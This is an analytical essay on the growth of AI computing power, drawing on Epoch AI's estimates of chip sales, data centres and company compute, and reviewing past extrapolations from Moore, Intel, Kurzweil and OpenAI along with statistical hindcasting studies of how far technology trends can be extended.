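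If developers stopped increasing their spending on each model but chips kept improving at their current rate, training compute would grow by only about 1.4× to 1.5× per year. Its doubling time would lengthen from five months to nearly two years.

### How a seven-month doubling became nine

New compute is easier to measure than training compute because chip companies report their revenue every quarter. Epoch AI divides Nvidia's revenue among chip types based on the company's comments on its earnings, then uses estimated prices to get the number of chips. Nvidia's fiscal quarters don't line up with calendar quarters, so Epoch interpolates.

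Epoch AI then converts the chips to H100-equivalents by their peak speed on 8-bit numbers, so a million of Google's TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100s. Epoch is least confident in its figures for Amazon's Trainium chips, for which most of the evidence is indirect.

In January 2026, Luke Emberson and colleagues at Epoch reported growth of 3.3× per year since 2022, with a 90% confidence interval of 2.7× to 4.1×, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. In October, Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You, also at Epoch, reported 2.5× per year since 2024 in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*. Both analyses use chip sales. A reader who saw only the two titles could easily conclude that growth had slowed sharply during 2026.

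Sales growth slowed after 2023, from about 6× that year to about 2.5× per year. One year at 6× followed by two at 2.5× gives a factor of 37.5 over three years, an average of 3.3× per year. Epoch used a different method, but this simple average matches its January figure almost exactly. If Epoch had kept the old starting point and growth had continued at 2.5×, the average doubling time at the end of 2026 would have been 7.3 months. Leaving out 2023 therefore accounts for almost all of the increase in the estimated doubling time from seven months to nine, which didn't require growth to slow in 2026.

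Both headlines describe growth in new compute, though only one uses the word "new". Emberson and colleagues fitted their trend to the compute sold in each quarter, but "global AI computing capacity" sounds like installed compute. A forecaster could therefore mistake the January figure for the growth of installed compute. Extending the January rate for five years also gives four times as much new compute as extending the October rate.

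The later starting date seems better for forecasting. The surge of 2023 came when companies rushed to buy Nvidia's new H100 after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and that initial rush can happen only once. Growth in Nvidia's revenue from computing products also slowed, from 3.4-fold in the fiscal year that ended in January 2024 to 2.6-fold in the next. Still, Epoch chose the later date after seeing where the surge ended, and it leaves less than three years of data.

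Growth may have slowed further since 2024. Epoch AI found some evidence of this, but it wasn't statistically significant and may reflect a lull between generations of chips. Nvidia had begun to ship its new Rubin chips but had recorded no revenue from them by July 2026. But according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Broadcom's shipments of Google's TPUs doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, to 2 million H100-equivalents. One supplier's best quarter isn't enough to rule out a slowdown, and quarterly sales vary so much that it may take another year of data to detect a modest one.

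### Installed compute after a slowdown

Adding up all sales to date gives an estimate of installed compute. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the total at more than 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026. This includes chips that are not yet in use. Epoch assumes elsewhere that a chip is first used between half a quarter and two quarters after it is sold. If sales grow 2.5× per year, a delay of one quarter makes the total in operation about 20% lower than the total sold. Failed or retired chips would lower the figure further.

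Installed compute reacts slowly when sales growth changes. If it grew by a factor of G last year, last year's sales make up 1 − 1/G of the total. If sales then grow by a factor of g, installed compute grows by

1 + g × (1 − 1/G).

The following table applies this to sales that grow roughly as Epoch describes until 2026, and then assumes that growth slows to 1.5× per year. Sales start at 1 in 2022, installed compute starts at 2, and no chip goes out of use.

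| Year | Growth in sales | Sales | Installed compute at year's end | Growth in installed compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | – | 1 | 2 | – |
| 2023 | 6× | 6 | 8 | 4.0× |
| 2024 | 2.5× | 15 | 23 | 2.9× |
| 2025 | 2.5× | 37.5 | 60.5 | 2.6× |
| 2026 | 2.5× | 94 | 154 | 2.5× |
| 2027 (assumed) | 1.5× | 141 | 295 | 1.9× |
| 2028 (assumed) | 1.5× | 211 | 506 | 1.7× |

When sales growth drops from 6× to 2.5× in 2024, installed compute still grows 2.9×, and the two rates take about two more years to meet. Installed compute lags in the same way after the assumed slowdown. During the 2023 surge, the lag has the opposite effect, and installed compute grows more slowly than sales.

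Measured capacity growth is close to the table's figures. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (November 2026), Jason Li found that computing capacity had grown 2.6× over a year. Capacity for running AI agents had grown 4.6×, according to an index that Epoch combines with its sales data. The H100-equivalent measures only peak speed, so it can miss much of the improvement in chips' performance on a particular kind of work.

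### The largest data centre and the largest customers

The record for computing power at a single site has doubled every seven months since SpaceXAI opened its Colossus 1 data centre in August 2024, according to Epoch AI. Colossus 1 started with about 100,000 H100-equivalents, Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta reached 370,000 in October 2025, and Meta's Prometheus reached 760,000 in May 2026. The record doubled roughly every seven months over both intervals, so the rate doesn't depend on one exceptional site. By November 2026, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 held the record with 1.5 million.

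Known plans fall short of this trend. Meta expects its Hyperion site to have 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028, the most of any planned site in Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. That would mean doubling about every ten and a half months from the November 2026 record. Doubling every seven months would require 5.9 million by then. The list covers only an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute, and owners may announce more plans or finish late.

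Most of the growth in computing power at the largest sites comes from making them bigger. The record for a single site's electrical power has doubled every ten months, or grown 2.3× per year, so computing power per watt must have risen by only about 1.4× per year to give the overall growth of 3.3× per year. A large site isn't necessarily used for an equally large training run, since its owner may use it for several jobs at once or rent it to other companies.

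OpenAI has disclosed the electrical power of the computing capacity it uses. It had 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and an estimated 1.9 at the end of 2025. That is growth of about 3.1× per year, but the rate is imprecise because OpenAI seems to have rounded the early figures to the nearest 0.1 gigawatt. Growth in 2024 could have been from 2.2× to 4.3×.

Converting OpenAI's electrical power capacity into computing power takes more assumptions, which Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) lays out. Epoch assumes that the capacity OpenAI adds each year has the same mix of chips as Nvidia's sales, after a short delay. The mix matters because Nvidia's newer GB200 counts as about 2.5 H100s but needs only 1.4 times as much power. Epoch also assigns a 10% chance that OpenAI's power figures include cooling and other overheads, which would leave less power for the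 chips. It estimates that OpenAI had 384,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024 and 1.74 million a year later, with a 90% interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million for the second figure.

As a check, Epoch estimated the same quantities from OpenAI's reported spending on cloud computing, which was $6.8 billion in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025. This gave 1.64 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, almost the same as the first method. But it gave 506,000 for the end of 2024, so estimated growth over the year was 3.2× instead of 4.5×. The ranges of error overlap, so the two results are consistent. Still, extrapolation depends on the growth rate, and two methods can give different growth rates even when their estimates of a company's current computing power are close.

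Anthropic's spending has grown even faster. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, put it at $433 million in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. The growth was uneven. Spending rose 5.8-fold in 2024 and 2.7-fold in 2025, and by the third quarter of 2026 its annual rate was almost six times the 2025 total. OpenAI's spending grew 3× per year. Both companies have outpaced the 2.5× growth of new compute by taking a larger share of the world's chips, which helps explain how training compute could grow faster than chip sales.

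### Kaplan's disclosure and the missing data

About half of the 1,102 notable models in Epoch's database have no figure for training compute, including many of the newest leading models. Data is especially limited after early 2025 for closed models, whose developers keep the parameters private. The recent part of the 5× trend is based on outside estimates, which exist for only a few recent models.

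In December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gave outsiders a rare chance to check such estimates. He wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and that public estimates have typically been too high. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, Anthropic later clarified that its figure includes the reinforcement learning that follows initial training, so omitting that stage can't be why the figure is lower than public estimates.

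Vladimir Nesov, who makes estimates of this kind, revised one in reply to the post. Nesov had thought that the Claude Opus 4 models initially took about 3 × 10^26 FLOP, based on some 50,000 H100s using 8-bit arithmetic. The new guess was 25,000 H100s using 16-bit arithmetic. Each change halves the estimate, giving about 7.5 × 10^25 FLOP. On a logarithmic scale, half of the correction therefore came from the number format rather than the number of chips. Nesov also noted that "most" leaves room for the largest Claude models to exceed 10^26 FLOP.

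Lower figures for Claude would have little direct effect on Epoch's 5× trend. The seven models with the highest estimates all come from OpenAI, xAI, Meta or Google, so the current top five would stay the same. The indirect effect could be larger, because outsiders use similar methods for other closed models. If the estimates for 2020 were right but all the estimates for 2026 were three times too high, growth over the six years would be 4.2× per year instead of 5×. If the 2026 estimates were ten times too high, it would be 3.4×. An error of the same proportion in every year wouldn't change the growth rate.

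Kaplan's figures are a bigger problem for using training compute to measure what a model can do. A common outside estimate for GPT-4, released in 2023, is 2 × 10^25 FLOP. A model that advanced the frontier in 2026 with less than 10^26 FLOP used less than five times as much, so compute grew by less than about 1.7× per year. *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (Radar Digital, 2026) reports that Kaplan credits rapid progress in algorithms. The most capable models are therefore not always the ones trained with the most compute, and the 5× trend describes only those with the most compute.

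Kaplan's disclosure doesn't affect the figures for chip sales, installed compute, the size of data centres or OpenAI's power use, because none of them depend on estimates of training runs. Nor is it evidence that Anthropic needs fewer chips. Epoch estimates that Anthropic had the equivalent of more than a million H100s at the end of 2025. At 40% of their peak speed, a million H100s can perform 10^26 operations in about a day and a half with 8-bit numbers, or three days with 16-bit. A training run of that size would use less than 1% of the fleet's time over a year. The rest is available for experiments, larger models and serving customers, so a company's demand for chips can keep growing for years even if its typical training run stays the same size.

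## How earlier extrapolations of computing power turned out

People have been extending trends in computing power since the 1960s, and the target dates of many of their forecasts have passed. Some forecasts were far too high and others far too low, sometimes for the same quantity.

### Moore's two forecasts

In 1965, Moore extrapolated from a handful of data points and predicted that the number of components on the most complex chip would grow about a thousandfold in ten years, from about 60 to 65,000. *Lithography and the Future of Moore's Law* (Moore, 1995) puts the most complex chip of 1975, a memory chip, at about 32,000. His prediction was very close for such a large extrapolation, since the number had doubled nine times instead of ten.

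Moore's next forecast, in 1975, was worse, although he had more data and understood the causes of growth better. His calculation implied that growth would slow immediately, because the memory chip had no wasted space left to remove. But he "knew too much," as he wrote in *Moore's Law at 40* (Moore, 2006): Intel was developing chips of the same type with four and sixteen times the capacity, so he allowed five more years before the slower rate set in. Those chips lost data when alpha particles from their packaging hit them, and Intel never sold them. Growth slowed at once. Over five years, doubling every year gives a factor of 32, while doubling every two years gives less than 6, so a forecast at the old rate was more than five times too high by 1980.

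Moore also underestimated and later overestimated the growth of wafers, the discs of silicon that manufacturers cut into chips. Early in his career he concluded that no chips would work on a wafer wider than three-quarters of an inch, because the quality of the silicon deteriorated so quickly. In 1975 he remarked that wafers had been growing about as fast as chips and should continue to. A colleague later pointed out that this implied a 57-inch wafer by 2000. By 2006 the industry was using wafers of about 12 inches, sixteen times his early limit and about a fifth of the extrapolation.

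### The 20-gigahertz processor

Around 2000, Intel made several public forecasts about clock speed. The fastest processor it sold over the following decade ran at just under 4 gigahertz.

| Forecast made | Target date | Predicted clock speed | Too high by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2000 | 2005–2010 | 10 gigahertz | 2.5 |
| February 2001 | 2010 | 20–30 gigahertz | 5–8 |
| June 2001 | about 2007 | nearly 20 gigahertz | 5 |
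| December 2001 | 2007 | 20–25 gigahertz | 5–6 |

The December 2000 forecast comes from a press release that Miller copied to a mailing list in *Intels 30 nanometer(s) transistor* (2000). The Pentium 4 then ran at 1.5 gigahertz, according to AnandTech's *Facts from Intel*. The next two forecasts come from *Microprocessors for the New Millennium* (Gelsinger, 2001), a talk by an Intel executive, and from an Intel press release (2001). Route Fifty's *Intel lays the foundation for 20-GHz chips* (2001) reported the last forecast.

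Clock speeds had nearly doubled every two years in the 1990s, a pace that would have taken the Pentium 4 to 48 gigahertz by 2010. Gelsinger's figure implies slower growth, with a doubling every 2.3 to 2.7 years, which is close to the average since Intel's first microprocessor in 1971. A cautious forecaster who used the longest available record instead of the latest decade would therefore have made the same mistake.

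Intel also recognized heat, the problem that stopped clock speeds from rising. Gelsinger projected the power that future chips would need if existing trends continued and found it "prohibitively large for any practical application". He recommended putting several processors on one chip and adding circuits for special tasks, which is largely what chipmakers went on to do. Yet he ended the same talk by predicting clock speeds of 20 to 30 gigahertz. In November 2001, Intel also named power and heat as limiting factors when it announced a transistor design and a new material that it expected to reduce both. Intel seems to have assumed that its engineers would solve the problem on schedule.

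The rest of Intel's forecast was good. In June 2001 it expected to make chips with a billion transistors, using 45-nanometre technology, in about 2007. In November 2007 it started selling 45-nanometre chips with up to 820 million transistors, but they ran at about 3 gigahertz.

A decade earlier, Intel had made the opposite error and predicted too low a clock speed. According to Gelsinger, the company predicted in 1989 that a processor in 2000 would have 50 million transistors and run at over 250 megahertz. The Pentium 4 had 42 million transistors and ran at six times that speed. Both times, Intel came close on the number of transistors but missed the clock speed by a factor of around six.

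### What Kurzweil expected $1,000 to buy

Kurzweil's forecasts are easier to check than most because he gave a price, a speed and a date. He predicted that a $1,000 computer would perform about a trillion calculations per second by 2009. In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) marked this as correct, citing a $500 Nvidia graphics card with a peak speed of 0.9 trillion calculations per second. That is fair if graphics chips count and peak speed is the measure, but most software of the time could not use nearly that much speed.

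He also expected supercomputers to reach 20 petaflop/s (20 × 10^15 FLOP/s) by 2009. He rated this forecast "essentially correct" because IBM had a machine running at just over 1 petaflop/s and was building one with a peak of 20 for 2012. The forecast was too high by a factor of more than ten, but only about three years early. When a quantity doubles every year or so, these describe the same error, which sounds much smaller when given in years.

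His forecast for 2019 missed by far more. Kurzweil wrote that a device costing $4,000 in 1999 dollars would perform 20 million billion (2 × 10^16) calculations per second, which he took to be the capacity of the human brain. *Kurzweil's bad predictions about 2019* (2019), a blog post, compared this with an Apple desktop that cost over $10,000 and performed 11 trillion. That comparison is a little unfair, because Apple's computers gave less computing power for the money than other hardware. In 2019, $4,000 in 1999 dollars was about $6,100, enough to buy four of Nvidia's RTX 2080 Ti graphics cards and a basic computer to hold them. Together the cards could perform at most about 54 trillion operations per second on 32-bit numbers, or 430 trillion on 16-bit numbers. The forecast was therefore about 370 times too high for 32-bit operations and nearly 50 times too high for 16-bit operations.

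Kurzweil's projection missed because it assumed too high a growth rate. Going from a trillion calculations per $1,000 in 2009 to 5,000 trillion in 2019 requires a doubling every ten months. Jaime Sevilla, the director of Epoch AI, told Filan in *Jaime Sevilla on Forecasting AI* that the price-performance of chips used for machine learning had improved by around 35% a year over roughly the last decade. At that rate, price-performance grows 20-fold in ten years, rather than 5,000-fold. Kurzweil projected a faster rate than any he had measured over a long period because he believed that growth in price-performance was "doubly exponential", meaning that the growth rate itself keeps rising.

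Kurzweil made a similar forecast that still has about eight years to run. In the Computer History Museum's *Ray Kurzweil Interview* (2009), he said that computation per dollar had grown a billionfold since he was a student and would do so again within 25 years. That also means doubling every ten months, so computation per dollar should have grown more than a millionfold by now. At 30% to 50% a year, it would have grown by a factor of between 90 and 1,000 since 2009.

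### From AlphaGo Zero to GPT-4

The clearest recent failure came from extrapolating the growth of AI training compute. OpenAI's 2018 analysis *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, better known as "AI and Compute", found that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. We can extend that trend to GPT-4 as follows.

1. AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, took two graphics cards between five and six days to train. At a third of the cards' peak speed, that comes to about 5 × 10^17 FLOP.
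2. AlphaGo Zero, a program by DeepMind that taught itself to play Go, used 300,000 times as much, or about 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP. DeepMind published it in October 2017.
3. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, which was 58 months later. At 3.4 months each, that allows 17.1 doublings, or growth by a factor of about 137,000.
4. The trend therefore predicts 2 × 10^28 FLOP. The usual estimate for GPT-4 is 2 × 10^25, so the prediction is a thousand times too high.

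Errors in the inputs can't explain a gap this large, since OpenAI aimed to estimate each model's compute to within a factor of two or three. Small changes to the growth rate have a larger effect.

| Growth rate assumed | Predicted compute for GPT-4 | Too high by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling every 3.4 months | 2.0 × 10^28 FLOP | 1,000 |
| Doubling every 3.5 months | 1.5 × 10^28 FLOP | 730 |
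| 10× per year | 1.0 × 10^28 FLOP | 510 |
| Doubling every 6.2 months | 9.8 × 10^25 FLOP | 5 |

OpenAI described its trend as roughly a factor of ten a year, and *Interpreting AI compute trends* (Carey, 2018) gave it as a doubling every 3.5 months. These are all roundings of the same result, but over five years the differences between them change the forecast by a factor of two. The last row gives a fit to 31 models from the same period, AlexNet to AlphaZero, with a doubling time of 3.7 months and a range of 2.8 to 6.2. A forecaster who had used the slow end of that range would have missed by only a factor of five. Much of the error came from extrapolating a single doubling time and ignoring its uncertainty.

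Staying on the trend would have required a run of 2 × 10^28 FLOP in 2022. That would have taken about 20 million of Nvidia's A100 chips running for ninety days at 40% of their peak speed. At roughly $10,000 each, the chips alone would have cost $200 billion. By comparison, OpenAI thought that the largest runs of 2018 used hardware costing less than $10 million.

OpenAI's history of the period helps explain why growth had been so fast. Before 2012, researchers rarely used graphics chips for machine learning. Until 2014, most of the large results used between one and eight of them, and by 2016 some used a hundred. Better methods for dividing up the work then allowed much bigger runs. These steps took researchers from hardware that a student could afford to hardware that only a large company would buy, and they could not be repeated. Further growth depended on better chips and bigger budgets.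 Sevilla suggested that companies raise those budgets gradually because a very large run can go badly wrong, so engineers want to learn from smaller ones first, and because waiting brings better algorithms and hardware.

Training compute grew 133-fold from AlphaGo Zero to GPT-4, doubling every 8.2 months on average, but the growth was uneven. *"AI and Compute" trend isn't predictive of what is happening* (2021), a post on LessWrong, found that the compute used in the largest training runs doubled less than once between 2018 and 2021, after doubling about ten times in the previous three years. To stay on the earlier trend, a model in 2021 would have needed about 100 times as much compute as GPT-3. Growth then resumed, and GPT-4 used about 60 times as much compute as GPT-3, which is about six doublings in 27 months.

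Even in 2021 it was hard to be sure that the trend had broken, because there were so few models at the top that a large disagreement about one of them could change the conclusion. One reader of the post pointed to an older estimate of 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP for AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the game StarCraft II, which would have put the trend roughly on track. Another reader corrected the post's own figure down to 6 × 10^22, a fortieth of the older estimate.

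OpenAI wrote that cost and physics would eventually end the trend, but that it would be a mistake to be confident of this happening soon. It later added data back to 1959, which showed a doubling about every two years until 2012. Someone who distrusted the recent boom and used that older rate would have predicted 8 × 10^23 FLOP for GPT-4, which is 25 times too low.

### Limits that did not arrive on time

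Forecasters have also predicted slowdowns that came late or not at all. In 1995 Moore could see no way for conventional optics to make features smaller than 0.18 micrometres, and he wrote that he had "no idea" what would happen beyond that. He admitted that he and others in the industry had once said the same about one micrometre. In 2007 Intel was selling chips from its 0.045-micrometre generation, still made with lenses and ultraviolet light.

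Progress sped up after his warning. Moore wrote in 2006 that the industry had been introducing a new generation of technology about every three years. Once companies recognized this pace, each tried to get slightly ahead of the others, and the interval shrank to two years. People who forecast a limit often understand the obstacles but can't know how thousands of engineers will respond to them, particularly when those engineers treat the trend as a schedule. By 2003 Moore had become more cautious about predicting the end. "No exponential is forever," he told an audience of chip designers, "but we can certainly delay 'forever'", according to InternetNews' *Intel Co-Founder Wants to Delay 'Forever'*.

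Moore was right about another limit, though. He noted in 1995 that chip sales were growing much faster than the world economy, and at that rate would make up 1% of world output by about 2005, 10% by 2025 and all of it by the middle of the century. He concluded that growth in sales had to slow, and said he would be surprised if they ever went much above 1%. In 2025 they came to about 0.7%. This argument was stronger than the one about optics because no invention can make one industry larger than the whole economy.

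In a 2022 report for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, Andrew Lohn and Micah Musser similarly argued that the compute used to train AI could not keep growing as it had over the previous decade, because training was expensive, AI chips were scarce, and very large models caused data congestion between processors. They thought it "almost certain" that developers could not overcome all three problems well enough to keep up the pace, and suggested that a slowdown might already have begun.

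They were right if they meant the 3.4-month doubling, which had ended several years before they wrote. But they also noted that one of the largest models of 2020 used 600,000 times as much compute as the leading model of 2012, a doubling every five months. The compute used for leading models has grown at almost the same pace since 2020, so by that comparison growth hardly slowed, though the compute used for the single largest run has grown more slowly.

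Companies overcame the cost problem mainly by spending more. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that capital spending by the largest cloud companies has quadrupled since the release of GPT-4 in March 2023, reaching $156 billion in the first quarter of 2026. That money covers far more than training, but it shows how far budgets could still rise. Chips were also scarce, as Lohn and Musser had said, but Sevilla recalled that manufacturers greatly expanded production to meet the surge in demand for H100s.

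Lohn and Musser's advice has held up better than their forecast. They urged governments to invest in talented researchers and better algorithms instead of simply outspending rivals on computing power. Kaplan's account of how Anthropic improved its models with fairly modest training runs supports their advice about algorithms.

### Forecasts that came close

Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, published a draft report in 2020 that estimated when AI might become transformative by comparing training compute with the computation in brains and in evolution. To get dates, she forecast how much compute developers could afford. She assumed that spending on the largest training run would reach $1 billion by 2025 and then double every two years, and that the compute a dollar buys would double about every two and a half years.

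Both assumptions did well up to 2025. Doubling price-performance every two and a half years means growth of 32% a year, near the bottom of the 30% to 50% range that Epoch AI's measurements suggest. xAI's Grok 4, one of the largest models of 2025, provides a rough check on spending. Outsiders estimate that it took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train, which would cost about $700 million on H100s running at 40% of their 16-bit peak and priced at $2 an hour. Because Cotra treated spending and price-performance separately, she could ask how much a company might plausibly pay, which people could ignore when extending OpenAI's line. However, the success of these inputs is little evidence about whether brains are a good guide to AI, and her assumption that spending would grow more slowly after 2025 has been tested for barely a year.

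Daniel Kokotajlo, another forecaster, predicted in 2021 that the largest model of 2024 would take 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train. Filan noticed that Epoch AI's estimate for Google's Gemini Ultra was the same. The exact match is luck, since Sevilla said the estimate could be off by a factor of five. Still, Kokotajlo's figure implies growth of about 3.5× per year from GPT-3, which was a far better guess than 10× per year.

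Epoch AI came closer still with capital spending. In February 2026 it projected $155.1 billion for the first quarter, and the actual figure was less than 1% higher, at $156.1 billion. This is a weak test of extrapolation, because the quarter was already under way and repeating the previous quarter's $140.6 billion would have been only 10% too low. Epoch's projection of $770 billion for the whole of 2026 is a harder test. To reach it, spending had to grow by about 14% a quarter over the remaining three quarters, compared with 11% in the first.

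### Which forecasts people remember

We can't infer from these cases how often extrapolation fails, because people remember forecasts for being spectacularly right or wrong. Moore's 1965 article is famous partly because its forecast came true. A year earlier, he had heard a panel of semiconductor executives make their own forecasts. Patrick Haggerty of Texas Instruments expected the industry to produce 750 million logic gates a year in about a decade, which Moore thought perceptive. Harry Knowles of Westinghouse expected 250,000 gates on a single wafer, which Moore and his colleagues thought ridiculous. Lester Hogan of Motorola expected a finished wafer to cost $10.

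Together the three forecasts implied that the whole industry would need only 3,000 wafers a year, at a total cost of $30,000. Knowles was right and Hogan was close, after adjusting for inflation and wafer size. Haggerty's estimate was far too low. Few people would know about any of these forecasts if Moore hadn't written about them forty years later. A collection that included only Moore's own forecasts would make the experts of 1964 look much better at forecasting than they were.

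Scoring a single forecaster has the same problem. Kurzweil accused his critics of selection bias, because one of them had discussed only eight of his predictions for 2009. He counted 147 predictions and scored them himself, judging 115 entirely correct and 3 wrong. Even the number of predictions is open to dispute. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism*, which called the scoring "a difficult and contentious exercise", lists his assessment of 108 predictions from the same book. A high overall score is also weak evidence that his hardware forecasts were accurate, since most of the predictions were about other things, such as eyeglass displays and education.

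Selection also affects which trends people extrapolate, because widely read articles are rarely about quantities growing at their usual rate. OpenAI published its analysis after five exceptional years, and AlphaGo Zero, an unusually large project, was near the end of the trend line. A trend that attracts attention because it has been unusually fast will tend to slow afterwards, even if nothing else changes. To find out how often extrapolations fail, and by how much, researchers have to choose forecasts by a rule that doesn't depend on how they turned out.

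## Statistical tests of how far a trend can be extended

One such rule is to make every forecast that the data allow. In *How predictable is technological progress?* (2015), the Oxford researchers J. Doyne Farmer and François Lafond did this with the cost records of 53 technologies, including transistors and beer. For each past year, they extended the trend using only the five latest yearly changes in cost, then checked the forecasts against what happened. They made 6,391 of these forecasts, which statisticians call hindcasts, for up to 20 years ahead.

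### Why errors grow with the horizon

Farmer and Lafond modeled the natural logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift, in which the logarithm changes each year by a fixed amount (the drift) plus random noise with variance K². The setback from a bad year is permanent in this model, so the forecast starts from the latest value. Someone who fits a trend line instead expects cost to return to the line after a bad year.

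Suppose the record contains m yearly changes and the forecast is for τ years ahead.

1. The forecaster estimates the drift by averaging the m changes. Each contains noise with variance K², so the average has a variance of K²/m.
2. The forecast multiplies the estimated drift by τ. That multiplies the error by τ and its variance by τ², which gives K²τ²/m.
3. Another τ yearly changes then take place, each with new noise of variance K². Together they add K²τ.
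4. Past and future noise are independent, so the variances add up to K²(τ + τ²/m).

The τ term comes from random future changes, and more past data cannot reduce it. The τ²/m term comes from not knowing the true growth rate, and it becomes the larger of the two once the forecast period is longer than the data record.

A ten-year forecast has a variance of (10 + 100/6)K², or 26.7K², when it is based on a six-year record, and (10 + 100/50)K², or 12K², when it is based on a fifty-year record. The standard deviations are 5.2K and 3.5K. Farmer and Lafond estimated K at 0.24 for the cost of a transistor, so the change in a typical year differed from the average change by roughly a quarter. The table uses this value to give the factor above or below the forecast within which the actual cost should fall in 95% of cases.

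| Years ahead | Six-year record | Fifty-year record | Six-year record, correlated noise | Fifty-year record, correlated noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.2 | 3.0 | 6.2 | 4.3 |
| 10 | 11 | 5.1 | 24 | 9.0 |
| 20 | 80 | 12 | 320 | 30 |

Transistors became about 150 times cheaper per decade in these data. With a six-year record of that trend, the forecast for the next ten years is that transistors will become between 13 and 1,700 times cheaper, even if the noise is uncorrelated. The true uncertainty is larger because the table assumes K is known, and six changes are too few to estimate it well.

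The last two columns allow for runs of good and bad years. Farmer and Lafond modelled these by carrying over a fraction θ of each year's shock into the next year, so each shock moves the cost by 1 + θ times its size in total. For long records and distant forecasts, this multiplies the variance by about (1 + θ)²/(1 + θ²), a simplification that Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017) give in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* With θ at 0.63, the value that best matched the hindcasts, the variance nearly doubles.

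### How well the formula held up

The hindcast errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts. Assuming uncorrelated noise made the predicted squared errors too small by about a factor of two, and setting θ to 0.63 corrected this at almost every horizon. The improvement is partly due to tuning, since Farmer and Lafond chose that value to match the errors. Estimating θ from the cost records gave only about 0.25, too low to account for the errors. Still, a single value for all the technologies fitted the errors across twenty horizons, and it could easily have failed to.

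Longer records also improved forecasts about as much as the formula predicts, at least up to 16 yearly changes. This suggests growth rates were fairly stable, and that a forecaster should normally use the whole record. An exception is a trend whose early part had a cause that can't recur, such as the rush to buy H100s in 2023. Beyond about eleven years, progress tended to be slightly slower than forecast, but few of the records are long enough to test this.

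Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and removed 13 that showed no statistically significant improvement, leaving the 53. Those removed included crude oil, petrol, corn, cane sugar and nuclear electricity, whose cost rose by about 14% a year. This was sensible because they wanted to study technologies that improve, but they judged improvement over the whole record, which an early forecaster could not have seen. A technology that improved for ten years and then lost its gains might have been excluded, so forecast errors are probably larger than those in the sample when all we know is that a technology has improved so far.

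The sample is also an odd one for judging computing, because it contains 39 chemicals and only four kinds of hardware: transistors, memory chips, hard disks and laser diodes. US milk production, with 79 years of data, supplied about a fifth of the hindcasts, although giving each technology equal weight made little difference. Technologies that improved faster had noisier growth. The noise, K, rose by about 0.76 for each unit of yearly improvement on the logarithmic scale, so computing hardware is among the hardest cases in the sample to forecast.

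Farmer and Lafond applied the method to solar panels, whose price had been falling by about 10% a year. At that rate, the price would fall by over 80% between 2013 and 2030. But from 33 yearly changes and a K of 0.15, they estimated about a 5% chance that panels would cost more in 2030 than in 2013.

Some of the records contain sudden breaks, but Farmer and Lafond argued that these were neither large nor common enough to make forecasting hopeless. Clock speed had a worse break when Dennard scaling ended. Extending its 1971–2004 trend to 2022 gives a speed about 80 times too high. With the transistor's K and correlated noise, the formula's 95% error bars would have covered an error of up to a factor of 29, so even bars this wide would have been too narrow.

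### What this means for AI compute

There seems to be no published hindcasting study of AI compute, and the record is almost too short for one. Yearly figures from 2020 to 2026 would allow only one hindcast of the kind Farmer and Lafond made, looking one year ahead, compared with 528 hindcasts from the transistor record.

The formula can still show how much a forecast depends on the kind of noise assumed. Epoch AI estimates that the price-performance of AI chips grows by 49% a year, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%. Over five years, that implies a gain of 7.3 times, with a range of 4.7 to 12.6. This range assumes that the data scatter around a fixed line. If price-performance instead follows a random walk with the same K as transistors, three years of data give a 90% range of 1.7 to 31. Nobody knows the right K for AI chips, but the wider range seems more realistic, given the jump when buyers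 moved to Blackwell.

Recent forecasts that depend on compute often base their error bars on little data. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), which forecasts the number of frontier models up to 2028, acknowledges that its 90% intervals often rest on six data points. One of its inputs, the largest model's share of compute, ranged from 0.46 in 2020 to 0.1 in 2024. Two sources disagreed about the future growth of total compute, and the forecasters weighted them by judgement. This is reasonable with so little data, but the resulting interval has no track record like that of the hindcasts.

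A review of the field, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), points out that extrapolation assumes continuity and can't predict plateaus or breakthroughs. It suggests comparing several independent trends and being more confident when they agree. Agreement is weaker evidence for compute, because training runs, chip sales and data centres all depend on the same companies' spending. If that spending slowed, all three trends could fail together.

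### Does progress follow time or production?

Extending a trend by date assumes that progress depends on time. Theodore Wright instead proposed, in a 1936 study of aircraft, that cost falls by a constant percentage every time cumulative production doubles. Under Wright's law, progress depends on how much manufacturers have built, perhaps because they learn by doing. When contrasted with Wright's law, "Moore's law" means that the cost of any technology falls exponentially with time.

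Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) compared six such formulas in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, using hindcasts for 62 technologies with records of 10 to 39 years. Wright's law forecast most accurately, with Moore's law close behind. A formula based on annual instead of cumulative production was less accurate at short horizons. One that combined time with cumulative production fitted past data well but forecast so badly that the researchers dropped it from the comparison. Errors varied about ten times more between technologies than between formulas.

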